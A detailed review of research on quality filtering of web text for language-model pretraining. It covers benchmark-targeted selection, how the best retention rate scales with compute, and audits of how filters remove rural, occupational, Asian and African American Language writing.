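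Targeting all ten tests together avoids most of these losses on those tests. To look for losses elsewhere, the researchers tested their 7-billion-parameter models from the longer runs on 39 other benchmarks. The model tuned to the ten core tests had the highest average on them, 66.5, but averaged 44.2 on the other 39, the same as the unfiltered model. On those 39, the DCLM-Baseline model averaged 46.3 and a BETR model tuned to them averaged 46.4. Compared with the unfiltered model, the model tuned to the core tests scored higher on language understanding (47.7 against 44.2) but lower on arithmetic, logic and similar puzzles (20.8 against 22.5).

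The 39 tests in this comparison come from the suite that DCLM's developers used to evaluate their own filters, so DCLM-Baseline had an advantage on them too. The result was also less stark in Nemotron-CC, a second pool that includes text rephrased by a language model. There the core-tuned model averaged 48.5 on the 39 tests, below DCLM's filter at 50.4 but well above unfiltered text at 45.0.

The opposite experiment gives better evidence that the benefits of filtering can extend to tests it did not target. In the first pool, the model trained on pages selected for the 39 tests averaged 65.0 on the core ten, compared with 63.3 for the model trained on unfiltered text. But HellaSwag fell from 60.5 to 58.3 and PIQA from 80.7 to 79.4. The compute multiplier for PIQA was 0.5, which means this selection needed twice as much computation as unfiltered text to reach the same score.

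Mizrahi and colleagues see the reversal as an example of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. Scores on ten varied tests can reasonably indicate general ability if developers choose their training text for other reasons, but if they choose it to raise those scores, high scores mainly show that the selection worked. BETR openly selects text to raise test scores, and does so in one step. DCLM's developers did something similar more slowly by trying several reference sets and cut-offs and keeping those with the best results, and Hugging Face also used test scores to choose its cut-off for FineWeb-Edu. Goodhart's law should apply less strongly to DCLM and FineWeb-Edu because their developers had far fewer choices to adjust.

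Benchmark scores also do not show which pages a good corpus needs. Models trained on DCLM-Baseline and on the BETR selection for the 39 tests have almost the same averages on both groups of tests, but the two corpora share only 32 per cent of their documents. As far as these tests can show, many pages in either corpus are therefore replaceable. A developer might be able to keep more dialect or personal writing without lowering the scores, although Mizrahi and colleagues did not try this.

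### Removing bad text or finding good text

If filtered text helps because it resembles the reference set, a model trained on it should also get better at predicting the reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this with 350-million-parameter models and five reference sets. As the filter became stricter, accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose, but the models usually got better at predicting the reference set at first and then got worse. When the reference set was KnowledgePile or OpenOrca (a collection of questions and model-written answers), models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted it worse than models trained on unfiltered text. The two measures consistently improved together only when the reference set was made up of ARC-Easy questions.

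This follows from the likelihood ratio, which gives a low score to reference texts that look like ordinary web pages. A classifier can also learn features unrelated to quality. The texts in OpenOrca are shorter than those in the web pool, and the classifier trained on them gave short pages higher scores. Filtering with that classifier still raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, so a gain in test scores does not show that a classifier recognises good writing.

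Many developers think of filtering as a substitute for training on a reference set that is too small. To test this idea, Nait Saada and colleagues used web text to build a reference set large enough to train on. They trained a classifier on OpenOrca and used the top 20 per cent of their pool as this set. They then trained a second classifier to recognise the set and kept the top 1 per cent of the pool. A model trained on that 1 per cent reached 53.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 50.1 per cent for a model trained on the reference set.

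The reference set was itself filtered web text, so the experiment shows that two rounds of filtering with a very strict cut can beat one round with a looser cut, not that web pages can beat an encyclopedia. DCLM's experiments come closer to testing that. When Li and colleagues replaced a third of DCLM-Baseline with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, forum answers and code, the average score fell from 31.1 to 29.9. The same change raised the score of C4, a less selective web corpus, from 23.7 to 25.9.

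Nait Saada and colleagues also propose a test of whether a score measures quality at all. It compares a supposedly clean dataset with a dirty one. They train one model on each, using the same amount of text, and measure how well both models predict the dirty text. The model trained on dirty text ought to win, because it has practised on the same material. If the other model does at least as well, they call the clean dataset better "data-conditioned". Writing L(A, B) for the prediction error on dataset B of a model trained on dataset A, the condition is

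L(clean, dirty) ≤ L(dirty, dirty)

This is possible only because real training is imperfect. Similarly, a child might learn the alphabet faster from clear print than from smudged print, and end up better at reading smudged pages too.

The researchers first tried the test on text whose quality is not in dispute. They made a series of datasets, each with the tokens scrambled in a larger share of its documents. A model trained on a less scrambled dataset usually predicted a more scrambled one better than the model trained on that more scrambled dataset did. The exception was the model trained on the unscrambled dataset, perhaps because it had not been trained on any scrambled text.

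Classifier scores did not show this pattern. Nait Saada and colleagues used OpenOrca as the reference set, divided the web pool into bands by score, and trained a model on each band. Models trained on higher bands did not consistently predict lower bands better. A model trained on average-scoring pages predicted both the bottom 30 per cent and the top 5 per cent better than models trained on those pages. The researchers suggest that the average pages may be more diverse.

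A filter that fails this test can still be useful. Scrambling changes the order of the words but not the subject, whereas pages with high and low classifier scores often differ in subject and style. Even excellent chemistry lessons would not teach a model to predict love letters. But the failure is a strong reason not to read the score as a single scale from bad text to good. In a summary for the 2026 ICML conference, Nait Saada and colleagues write that current filters "may not measure data quality as directly as commonly assumed".

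Removing bad text probably explains only part of the DCLM-Baseline results, although the researchers think filters help mainly in this way and much less by picking out a tiny "golden" subset. Fixed rules had already removed much of the junk from that pool, yet the classifier added 8.5 points on MMLU and nothing on HellaSwag or PIQA. Removing bad text should help more evenly across the three benchmarks. The MMLU gain more likely came from the filtered corpus's larger share of text explaining academic subjects. The researchers' evidence is also narrower, since most of their experiments used small models and a single science test.

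### What a higher score supports

With the same training compute, a filtered corpus can produce a model that answers more questions on academic subjects, and some of the benefit extends to tests that nobody targeted. These gains are not evidence that the discarded pages are worse for every purpose, because a benchmark can reveal a loss only if some of its questions depend on the missing text.

None of the 49 benchmarks in the Apple study, which include all eight that Hugging Face used, is designed to test dialect, personal writing or the ability to represent disputed opinions. A few include related material, such as the dialogue in the novels behind LAMBADA. Social IQA has questions about people's feelings and motives, and BBQ measures whether a model relies on stereotypes about social groups. MMLU has questions about moral scenarios but accepts only one answer to each. Li and colleagues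 list fairness among the areas that DCLM's tests still need to cover. A model could probably do very well on all 49 benchmarks without knowing that "she be working" and "she working" mean different things, or how a laid-off worker might describe the closure of a factory. These scores might hardly change if a filter removed every page written in AAL.

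## Whether strict filtering still pays at larger scale

A stricter filter improves the average page but leaves fewer pages, so a long training run has to use each of them several times. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the paper on BETR, puts typical production runs at more than 15 trillion tokens. FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion, so a run of that length would go through it almost 12 times. The looser cut-off of 2 keeps enough text that the same run would need fewer than three passes. A model usually learns less from a page with each repetition, so at some point a new mediocre page becomes more useful than an excellent one the model has already seen many times.

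### Early evidence that a filter can be too strict

In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Leo Gao of the research group EleutherAI tested whether stricter filtering always helps, as is commonly assumed. Gao trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on web text selected with a GPT-3-style filter, which discarded 41 per cent of pages at its loosest setting and 93 per cent at its strictest. Gao ran the stricter settings over more raw pages so that every model trained on 40 gigabytes of text. As the filter became stricter, average accuracy on 13 tests rose and then fell. On almost every test, some looser setting beat the strictest one.

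Repetition cannot explain the fall, since all the models had equal amounts of text. Gao attributed the fall to Goodhart's law. The classifier had learned to recognise Reddit-linked pages, but resemblance to them is only a rough guide to quality, and a very strict cut favours pages that share their superficial features. To check this, Gao measured how much of each filtered set resembled books. That share held steady until the filter discarded about 60 per cent of pages, then dropped sharply. Scores on LAMBADA, whose passages come from novels, fell only after the filter discarded roughly another 20 per cent. Medical abstracts also began to disappear before scores fell on a test based on them. These two comparisons are limited evidence, but they suggest that a filter can remove much of one kind of writing before scores fall on the most closely related benchmark.

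Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, measured how repeating training data affects CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. From a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs, they kept the 10% whose captions best matched their images. After 128 million training examples, the model trained on the filtered pairs scored 7.5 points higher than one trained on the whole pool, averaged over 18 tests. After about 450 million, when each filtered pair had been used more than 30 times, the model trained on the whole pool overtook it.

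The researchers describe this decline with a half-life. They write the error after n examples as y = a·nᵇ + d, where d is the error that no amount of data removes. The exponent b is negative, and the further it is below zero, the more useful the data. When an example comes up for the (k + 1)th time, its exponent shrinks to

b × (½)^(k/τ)

With a half-life τ of 4, for example, the exponent on the fifth pass is half its value on the first. The best cut therefore depends on how long the developers plan to train. The exact crossing point may not apply to language models, because CLIP training compares examples with one another and the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the pool's size. Goyal and colleagues expect that a larger pool could delay the crossing.

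### How the best retention rate grows with compute

In language models, the best cut loosens with scale even when no page is repeated. Mizrahi and colleagues used BETR's ranking to keep the top 3, 10 or 30 per cent of tokens, or all of them, and compared the results at different amounts of compute. On the Nemotron-CC pool, the best of the four rates was 3 per cent for a training run of 10²⁰ operations and 30 per cent for one of 10²³. (Training takes about six operations per parameter per token.) They summarise the trend with the formula

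F = 0.00004 × C^0.25

where F is the best retention rate in per cent and C is the number of operations. On the pool from DCLM, the best rate rises more slowly:

F = 0.006 × C^0.14

For a run of 10²³ operations, C^0.14 is 10^(23 × 0.14) = 10^3.22, or about 1,660. Multiplying by 0.006 gives 9.96, so the filter should keep about 10 per cent of the tokens. At 10²⁰ operations, the formula gives 3.8 per cent. A thousand times more compute therefore justifies keeping 2.6 times as much of this pool, compared with 5.6 times as much of Nemotron-CC. This may be because Nemotron-CC is better text to begin with. It includes rephrased text and has fewer near-duplicates, so its lower-ranked pages may be more worth keeping.

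Both formulas are rough. They are based on four retention rates and on models trained with at most about 6 × 10²¹ operations, so the values for 10²³ are extrapolations. They also assume that developers divide extra compute most efficiently between a larger model and more text. Many developers instead train a fairly small model for a very long time because it is cheaper to run. When Mizrahi and colleagues fixed the size at 6.6 billion parameters, the best retention rate on Nemotron-CC followed F = 0.26 × D^0.13, where D is the number of training tokens. For 15 trillion tokens, this gives only about 13 per cent.

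Since all these models trained on their text only once, the shift towards looser filters must have a cause other than repetition. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that small models need more selective text, while large ones can learn from noisier, more varied text. In practice, repetition would favour looser filters further. The top 10 per cent of Nemotron-CC contains only 630 billion tokens, so a run of 15 trillion tokens would have to go through it 24 times. The formulas don't account for the harm from this repetition, so they probably recommend filters that are too strict for long runs.

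### A small pool where no filter wins

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested the extreme case of removing the filter altogether. Their title refers to an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that methods built on human knowledge eventually lose to simpler ones that make better use of growing compute. They compared datasets by the lowest loss, or prediction error, that any amount of training could reach. For a dataset D, they looked for

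L*(D) = the minimum of ℓ(D, M, N) over all M and N

where M is the number of parameters, N is the number of training steps, and ℓ is the loss of the resulting model. Cost plays no part in this comparison. A dataset that needs a hundred times as much computation still wins if its best model has a lower loss.

Using all of Common Crawl would have been far too expensive, so the researchers applied five filters from the DCLM project to a random sample of 670 million of its tokens.

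| Filter | What a page needs to pass | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | At least two very common English words | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Few repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | A high enough score from a language classifier | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | All of the above and several similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | The RefinedWeb rules, removal of duplicates and DCLM's quality classifier | 2.1% |

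The unfiltered pool went from the worst of the six datasets to the best as compute increased. The smallest models, with 15 million parameters, did worse on the unfiltered pool than on data from the four looser filters, and longer training seemed unlikely to close the gap. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered pool than on data from any of the five filters, once they had trained long enough. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a model with 1 billion parameters trained on the unfiltered pool. A loss of 3.37 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it had to choose among 29 equally likely tokens.

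DCLM-Baseline kept only 14 million tokens, 2.1 per cent of the 670-million-token pool, which makes the comparison look unfair. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated it with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, more than RefinedWeb's filters had kept from the pool. The unfiltered pool still gave better results when the model was large enough and trained for long enough.

They also added two kinds of junk to the pool: random strings made from 10,000 invented words such as "hqovl", and additional web pages with their words in random order. Both kinds raised the loss of the smallest model. In the model with 330 million parameters, the shuffled pages lowered the loss after about 11 billion training tokens, even when there were several times as many of them as normal pages. Only the largest dose, eight times the size of the pool, had not yet helped when training stopped. The random strings did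 not help consistently, but they did less harm as the models grew.

A model can still learn which words belong together from a shuffled page. In Mohri and colleagues' example, "The capital of France is Paris", the words "France" and "Paris" appear together in any order. But the model trained with shuffled pages lost its advantage on the first token of a document, where it had no context to show whether the words would be in order.

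To explain why size matters, the researchers analysed a much simpler model, a linear network. Its training data contain several independent patterns, and a network with r dimensions can learn r of them. If the patterns contribute σ₁², σ₂² and so on to the error, in descending order, the lowest error it can reach is

σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + noise

Suppose a network has two dimensions and its training data contains two useful patterns, which contribute 9 and 4. The network can learn both. If junk adds a pattern that contributes 5, the network does best by learning the 9 and the 5, so it loses the useful 4. A network with three dimensions learns all three patterns, and the junk does no harm. The size of a contribution depends partly on how often a pattern occurs, so a small network tends to lose rare patterns first. A language model is far more complicated, but the example fits the experiments.

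Extra capacity does not help if the discarded pages are wrong, because a model will learn a false claim that it reads often enough. Mohri and colleagues therefore searched Common Crawl for pages related to MMLU questions in four subjects and had a language model judge them. On average, they found between 2 and 6 pages per question that supported the correct answer and at most 0.23 that contradicted it. The check is brief and covers only exam subjects, where false claims may be rarer than in politics or health advice.

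### Projecting the result to all of Common Crawl

Mohri and colleagues tested whether the result for 670 million tokens held in larger pools, of up to 10 billion tokens, but only for RefinedWeb, not for DCLM-Baseline. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered pool needed about one pass to beat RefinedWeb's best result when the pool held 670 million tokens, three passes when it held 2 billion, and ten when it held 10 billion. A pool 15 times larger therefore needed about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer passes, and an 80-million-parameter model trained on the 10-billion-token pool never caught up.

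The researchers extended this pattern to DCLM's full pool of 240 trillion tokens under two alternative assumptions. The first was 600 training tokens per parameter, the ratio of a recent model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the second was four passes over the pool. In both cases the crossing was near 10³⁰ operations. At six operations per parameter per token, the first assumption implies a model of about 17 trillion parameters trained with some 40 passes over the pool, and the second implies a model of about 170 trillion parameters.

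The projected crossing is 2,000 times higher than the compute used in the largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI also estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a 2,000-fold increase would take a little under five years. In a December 2026 forum post in *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) relays a statement by Anthropic that most of its frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including the training after pretraining. A commenter replied that the company's largest models may have used more.

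The date of any crossing is very uncertain. If BETR's formulas held indefinitely, the best retention rate would reach 100 per cent near 10³⁰ operations for the DCLM pool, which is consistent with the projection, but at about 4 × 10²⁵ for Nemotron-CC, less than Grok 4 used. Both calculations extend the formulas far beyond the experiments, and both pools had already passed through basic filters. Mizrahi and colleagues warn that a different kind of curve might fit better as the rate approaches 100 per cent.

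Mohri and colleagues list several other reasons for caution. They tested only dense transformers, which use every parameter for each token. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some, may be less stable on poor text. They stopped the experiments after pretraining, so they did not test whether the advantage survives later stages. Small random samples contain fewer duplicates than the full archive, and the pool predates 2023, so it probably contains little AI-generated text. Developers could also enlarge a filtered corpus with synthetic text, though that might only push the crossing to a higher level of compute. But if poor pages help mainly by discouraging memorisation, synthetic text might be better at any scale.

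### Repeating a small filtered set

Other researchers have found that a small filtered set works well even after many passes. Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026), in *Repetition over Diversity*, studied German, which has hundreds of billions of tokens of web text, compared with trillions in English. They started with the 496 million German documents in FineWeb2 and trained three classifiers, one each for coherence, informativeness and educational value. About 5 per cent of the documents passed all three, leaving 28 billion tokens.

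They then trained models on 100 billion tokens, using either 3.6 passes over the core or one pass over a random sample of the full collection. With 350 million parameters, the model trained on the core averaged 39.2 per cent on six tests, compared with 34.4 for the random sample. The lead was 4.9 points at that size and 5.1 points with 1 billion parameters. Extending the smaller models' training to 200 billion tokens, or 7.2 passes over the core, did not remove the lead. Models that started on random text and switched to the core halfway through came close to those trained on the core throughout, but never overtook them. The models trained on the core also kept their advantage after the researchers trained the models to follow instructions.

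However, repeating a filtered set helps only if the set is good. A model trained for 4.8 passes over another team's filtered German corpus of 21 billion tokens averaged 33.1, below the random sample. A much looser filter, the coherence classifier alone, kept 61 per cent of the documents. A model trained on a sample of them averaged 36.5, achieving more than 40 per cent of the core's gain over the random sample. It scored almost as well as the core on HellaSwag (40.5 against 41.1) and slightly better on LAMBADA (38.3 against 37.6). The stricter criteria helped mainly with science questions, as DCLM's filter did in English.

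In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) compared two English datasets, DCLM-Baseline and its larger source, RefinedWeb. Ten passes over DCLM-Baseline beat a single pass over ten times as much RefinedWeb text at every compute budget they tested. This required increasing weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small and so discourages it from memorising its training text. In their largest experiment, with 12.6 billion parameters and 252 billion training tokens, ten passes with the usual weight decay scored 48.9 on DCLM's 22 tests, and doubling the weight decay raised this to 52.3. Training once on ten times as many different tokens from DCLM-Baseline scored 55.0, so repeating text was still less effective than using new text from the same dataset.

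Fang and colleagues expect that when developers have much more compute than text, a few passes over RefinedWeb will beat very many passes over the stricter DCLM-Baseline, reversing their result. They also tried varying the number of copies of each page according to its score. When they had about twice as much text as they needed, and much of it was duplicated, the best approach used up to five copies of the highest-scoring pages and fewer of lower-scoring ones. It slightly beat using five copies of only the best pages, with an average of 41.2 against 40.4. A developer short of text may therefore do better to keep one copy of middling pages than to discard them.

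### Why these results are compatible

Fang and colleagues and the German team fix the amount of training and look for the text that gives the best results, whereas Mohri and colleagues train on each dataset for as long as it helps. RefinedWeb filtering keeps 13 per cent of Mohri and colleagues' 10-billion-token pool, so ten passes over the whole pool take as much training as 77 passes over the filtered text. Neither Fang and colleagues nor the German team repeated their filtered text nearly that often.

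The German experiments were also far from running out of unfiltered text. In the random sample, 129 million documents contain 100 billion tokens. At that ratio, the full collection holds about 385 billion, and even the longest run would have covered only about half of it. At that stage, a filter can improve the text and still leave the model enough to train on. Mohri and colleagues found that the unfiltered pool gives better results only later, when the model is large relative to its pool and gains little from further training on the filtered text.

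The studies also use different tests. Aynetdinov and colleagues and Fang and colleagues compare benchmark scores, and strict filters are especially good at raising scores on academic questions. Mohri and colleagues mainly compare loss on running text. They also ran three benchmarks, ARC-Easy, PIQA and Social IQA, and found roughly the same trends, though with much more noise. None of these experiments comes close to the size of a frontier run, so the results show what could happen at that scale but don't establish when it will.

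### What more compute would mean for diversity

Part of the conflict between benchmark scores and diversity therefore depends on compute. A developer with little compute loses some performance with every token of training on a less useful page. If a developer has plenty of compute but too little text, a looser filter could both improve the scores and keep more varied writing. Small models trained for a very long time are closer to the first case, because their best retention rate rises slowly.

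A looser filter would still not treat all groups equally. In the earlier example of groups A and B, a filter that kept 10 per cent of A left B with 2,840 pages. Keeping 30 per cent of A would leave B with about 10,250 pages, more than three times as many. But B's share of the corpus would rise only from 2.9 to about 3.5 per cent, well short of its 5 per cent share of the pool.

The 2026 experiments also do not show that models learn dialects better from unfiltered text. Mohri and colleagues measured loss on two filtered datasets, the English part of C4 and FineWeb-Edu, and on Cosmopedia, a collection of texts written by a language model. Discarded pages help a model predict such text, but this is weak evidence of how well it would predict a diary or a post in AAL. The German team tested school knowledge, common sense and the ability to continue stories, and did not check its models for bias.

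The shuffled pages improved predictions even though they had no grammar left, which is another reason not to treat a lower loss as evidence that a model has learned a dialect. A model could similarly learn facts and associations from a post in AAL without learning what "she be working" means.

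## Which writers and dialects are removed

Most web pages carry no record of who wrote them, so researchers cannot directly count the rural writers or dialect speakers whose pages a filter removes. Three audits instead score texts that come with a clue to the writer's background: the address of a school, an "about me" page or the grammar of the text itself.

### School newspapers

Gururangan and colleagues needed one kind of text from many places, so they chose American high-school students' online newspapers. They collected 910,000 articles, dating from 2010 to 2019, from 1,410 schools that used the same website template. They scored each article with their replica of GPT-3's filter, averaged the scores for each school, and linked the averages to official data on the school and its neighbourhood.

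A regression on the 968 schools with enough data estimates how the average score changes with one characteristic when the others stay the same. Scores were lower in rural counties, and higher for larger schools and in areas with more college-educated adults or more expensive homes. Each effect is modest. An average score one percentage point higher goes with a county that is 14 percentage points more urban, a neighbourhood where 17 more adults in every 100 have a degree, or homes worth twice as much.

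These effects add up because rural areas often have smaller schools, cheaper homes and fewer graduates. Two hypothetical public schools, each with 16 students per teacher, illustrate this. The first has 500 students and is in an entirely rural county, in an area where 15 per cent of adults have a degree and the median home is worth $150,000. The second has 2,000 students and is in an entirely urban county, in an area where 60 per cent of adults have a degree and the median home is worth $600,000. The regression predicts average scores of about 0.23 for the first and 0.36 for the second, and rural location accounts for just over half of the gap. Under GPT-3's random rule, an article scoring 0.23 has a 0.6 per cent chance of being kept, and one scoring 0.36 has a 1.2 per cent chance. The real difference in how often the two schools' articles are kept could be larger or smaller, because the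 regression predicts only average scores and most of the articles kept would score close to 1.

When Gururangan and colleagues added county vote share in the 2016 presidential election to the regression, newspapers' scores were 1.1 points lower for each additional 10 points of Republican vote share, and the effects of rural location and home values were no longer statistically significant. They left vote share out of their main model because they think wealth and geography are more likely than parents' politics to affect how students write. That is reasonable, but rural location and Republican voting overlap so much that these data cannot show which, if either, matters in itself. The effects of education and school size persisted in every version of the regression.

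The filter did not favor privileged schools on every measure. Public schools scored 1.5 points higher than otherwise similar private schools. The percentages of Black and Hispanic students had no significant effect once the regression included the other characteristics. That second result is weak evidence of how the filter treats AAL, since students who speak it at home may well write for the school paper in the English their teachers expect.

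Together, the characteristics in the main model explain only 14 per cent of the variation between schools. The model also omits the articles' subject matter, which the same study found can shift an article's score far more than any of these characteristics. Urban newspapers might score higher partly because their students write more about national politics. The sample excludes schools without an online newspaper, and probably the wealthiest schools, which may have their own publishing platforms. The audit does establish a consistent tilt in one influential type of filter, within a kind of writing that varies much less than the web does.

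### Website owners and their occupations

*AboutMe* covers a much wider range of writers and filters. It used 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl that had a page about the owner. Programs inferred from this page whether the owner was a person or an organisation, what the person did, and which country the site was associated with. The study then ran ten filters on one other page chosen at random from each site. Five of the filters measure resemblance to a reference set, one is the Gopher rules, and four are language identifiers.

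For most of the filters that produce a score, the researchers simulated a strict cut, which keeps only the top 10 per cent of pages, and a lenient cut, which removes only the bottom 10 per cent. If occupation made no difference, the strict cut would keep about 10 per cent of each occupation's pages and the lenient cut would remove about 10 per cent. The table shows some of the occupations furthest from these rates.

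| Reference set | Share kept under the strict cut | Share removed under the lenient cut |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages, as for GPT-3 | News correspondents 38%, game developers 37% | Home inspectors 33%, estate agents 23% |
| Reddit-linked pages only | Game developers 43%, software engineers 34% | Home inspectors 31%, estate agents 25% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | News correspondents 32%, mayors 30% | Quilters 25%, home inspectors 24% |
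| Wikipedia only | Sopranos 33%, composers 31% | Wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20% |

These results mostly follow from the subjects in each reference set. Wikipedia, for example, has many articles about classical music and few about damp basements. Pages from high-scoring occupations scored even higher when they used more of the occupation's vocabulary, but such vocabulary did not help pages from the lowest-scoring occupations and sometimes lowered their scores. The filters therefore select largely by subject. Because people write about their work, this also selects writers by occupation.

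One filter can favour a group that another disfavours. The Wikipedia classifier's lenient cut removed 18 per cent of pages by women who called themselves a "mummy", nearly twice the average. One of the language identifiers kept 29 per cent of the same group's pages under its strict cut, nearly three times the average. A pipeline that uses both could favour these women's pages at one step and remove them at the next, but *AboutMe* tested each filter separately.

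Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all five resemblance filters. The link is statistically significant, but the prestige ratings reflect American opinion and cover only 462 of the 780 roles in the study. Better-paid occupations did better on only two filters, the Gopher rules and the one that measures perplexity with a model trained on Wikipedia.

### Individuals, organisations and countries

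On average, individuals' pages scored higher than organisations' pages on every filter that gives a score. The researchers had expected the reverse, because organisations can pay for editing. With GPT-3's reference set, the strict cut kept 15 per cent of individuals' pages and 8 per cent of organisations' pages, so individuals' share of the pool rose from 25 to 37 per cent. The Gopher rules removed 25.9 per cent of individuals' pages and 28.3 per cent of organisations'.

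Organisations' pages scored lower than individuals' partly because many organisations sell things, and product pages tend to be short and repetitive. The difference mostly remained when the researchers compared pages on the same subject. With GPT-3's reference set, individuals' pages scored significantly higher in 92 per cent of subjects. The exception was the filter based on pages that Wikipedia cites, which scored individuals' pages significantly higher in only 32 per cent.

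This is good evidence against the idea that quality filters simply replace people with institutions. It does not show that informal writing is safe from removal, because "individuals" here includes photographers, authors and consultants with professional websites. Personal blogs resemble the group in the earlier example whose scores are unusually spread out. The strict cut with GPT-3's reference set kept 16 per cent of pages from sites in a group marked by words such as "blog", "like" and "love", and the lenient cut removed 16 per cent. A strict filter would therefore increase these sites' share of the corpus while discarding most of their pages.

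The clearest geographical difference is between Asia and other regions, especially in language identification. CLD2, the language identifier used for *The Pile*, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Many of the Eastern Asian sites are about manufacturing equipment, which scores low everywhere. But even after the researchers accounted for subject, page length and type of owner, Asia had the lowest scores of any continent on all four language identifiers.

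They suggest two causes. The identifiers sometimes mistake English for another language when it contains many local names of people, products or places. Other pages mix languages, for example by printing an English text beside its Chinese translation, and an identifier that assigns one language to the whole page may give it too low a score for English. *AboutMe* probably understates the loss, because its researchers started with pages that another identifier had already scored above 0.5 for English.

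The researchers found no reliable link between a country's economic size and its scores. Three filters' scores correlated weakly with gross domestic product, but the correlations disappeared when they left out China, which has a very large economy and low scores. Gross domestic product measures total output, on which India ranks far above Norway, so this test does not show whether filters favour countries where people are richer. The researchers had also expected higher scores for countries where English is an official or main language, but the scores of countries with different levels of English use overlapped considerably.

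### African American Language in finished corpora

Neither of these audits measures dialect. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) measures AAL in a range of open corpora, using samples of the largest ones. It uses a detector that other researchers had built from Twitter posts. The detector estimates how likely a text is to belong to each of several varieties of English, and Deas and colleagues counted a document as AAL when that was the most likely variety.

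| Corpus | Main filtering | Share of documents flagged as AAL |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | Relatively light | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | Fixed rules | 0.12% |
| FineWeb | Language identification and fixed rules | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Fixed rules and DCLM's quality classifier | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | FineWeb's filters and educational ratings | 0.0009% |

The shares generally fall as filtering becomes stricter, but the corpora also differ in other ways. RefinedWeb's share is four times FineWeb's, although they use similar kinds of filters. The figure for RedPajama-v2 is uncertain. It has a margin of error of 0.09 percentage points, and Deas and colleagues also report 684,099 flagged documents in a sample of 176 million, which would give 0.39 per cent instead.

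FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu allow a better comparison because the second is a filtered version of the first. The flagged share fell from 0.03 per cent in FineWeb to about one thirtieth of that in FineWeb-Edu, so a flagged page was roughly 30 times less likely than other pages to survive the educational filter.

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters on texts from RedPajama-v2. The detector had labelled half of these texts as AAL and half as White Mainstream English, each with a probability of at least 80 per cent. White Mainstream English is their term for the variety that people associate with white Americans and in which most of Wikipedia is written. Thirteen of the filters gave the AAL texts lower average scores. These included the language identifier, the toxicity classifier, and most of the quality filters.

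Two of the three exceptions are classifiers that use Wikipedia as their reference set. Critics of Wikipedia-based filters would expect the opposite, and the study does not explain the result. Subject matter may be the reason, since Wikipedia covers musicians extensively and many of the flagged texts are about music. The AAL texts were about a third shorter on average. *AboutMe* found that shorter pages score lower on almost all of its filters, so length might account for some of the gap on the other 13.

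### How reliable the AAL detector is

The detector is the weakest part of this evidence. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American Language (AAL), all trained in linguistics or computational linguistics, to judge 1,054 texts from C4. They found features of AAL in 44.7 per cent of the texts that the detector rated 50 to 60 per cent likely to be AAL. This share fell as the detector's rating rose, to 23 per cent of texts rated 90 per cent or higher.

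Many of the false alarms were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne. Others were in different varieties, including Hawai'i Creole. One flagged lyric contains the line "Catch am, catch am!", which looks like West African Pidgin. For the test of 16 filters, the researchers used only texts that the detector rated at least 80 per cent likely to be AAL, the range in which the annotators confirmed the fewest as AAL. If the detector performs similarly on RedPajama-v2, roughly 70 per cent of the supposed AAL texts in that test were something else, such as lists of search terms, which a filter should give low scores.

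Even the texts with real features of AAL were often poor examples of it. The annotators judged 51 per cent of those in C4 unlikely to be the work of native speakers. Most of these looked machine-generated, but some were company posts that imitated AAL to sell products. At least 12 per cent of the flagged documents in C4 shared phrases of eight tokens or more with published hip-hop lyrics, which differ from the way people usually talk or write to a language model. Removing an advertiser's imitation could improve how a corpus represents AAL, even though the measured share of AAL would fall.

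Removing junk probably does not fully explain the steepest fall, from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu. For that, about 97 per cent of the flagged pages in FineWeb would have to be false alarms, but the annotators' results for C4 imply a rate between 55 and 77 per cent. At those rates, removing all the junk and nothing else would leave the flagged share at between a quarter and a half of its original level, whereas it actually fell to a thirtieth. This calculation is incomplete because the annotators did not check any flagged documents with a probability below 50 per cent, which made up most of those in C4.

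So FineWeb-Edu has very likely lost most of the AAL that was in FineWeb. The dialect itself may not have caused the loss, because an educational filter also removes most lyrics, celebrity news and casual conversation in any dialect. Among the few flagged C4 documents whose websites the researchers could categorise, most came from entertainment sites. To isolate the effect of dialect, researchers would have to score the same content in AAL and in White Mainstream English, as Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did for encyclopedic style.

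### C4's word list and filters for harmful text

Google used a simpler filter to build C4, an older dataset, removing every page that contained any word from a public list of obscene and offensive terms. Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined the result in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). According to Gururangan and colleagues' summary of their findings, the list disproportionately removed text by and about minority groups. Such a filter can remove a health page or a discussion of discrimination for containing a word such as "sex", as easily as it removes pornography.

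Deas and colleagues confirmed part of this with two versions of C4 that differ only in the word list. The list removed about 8 per cent of documents overall but 37 per cent of those that the detector flagged as AAL. Sentences without a form of "be", such as "he running", were the most common grammatical feature before the list was applied and much less common afterwards. The researchers suggest that the list may therefore affect AAL speakers differently depending on their region and class.

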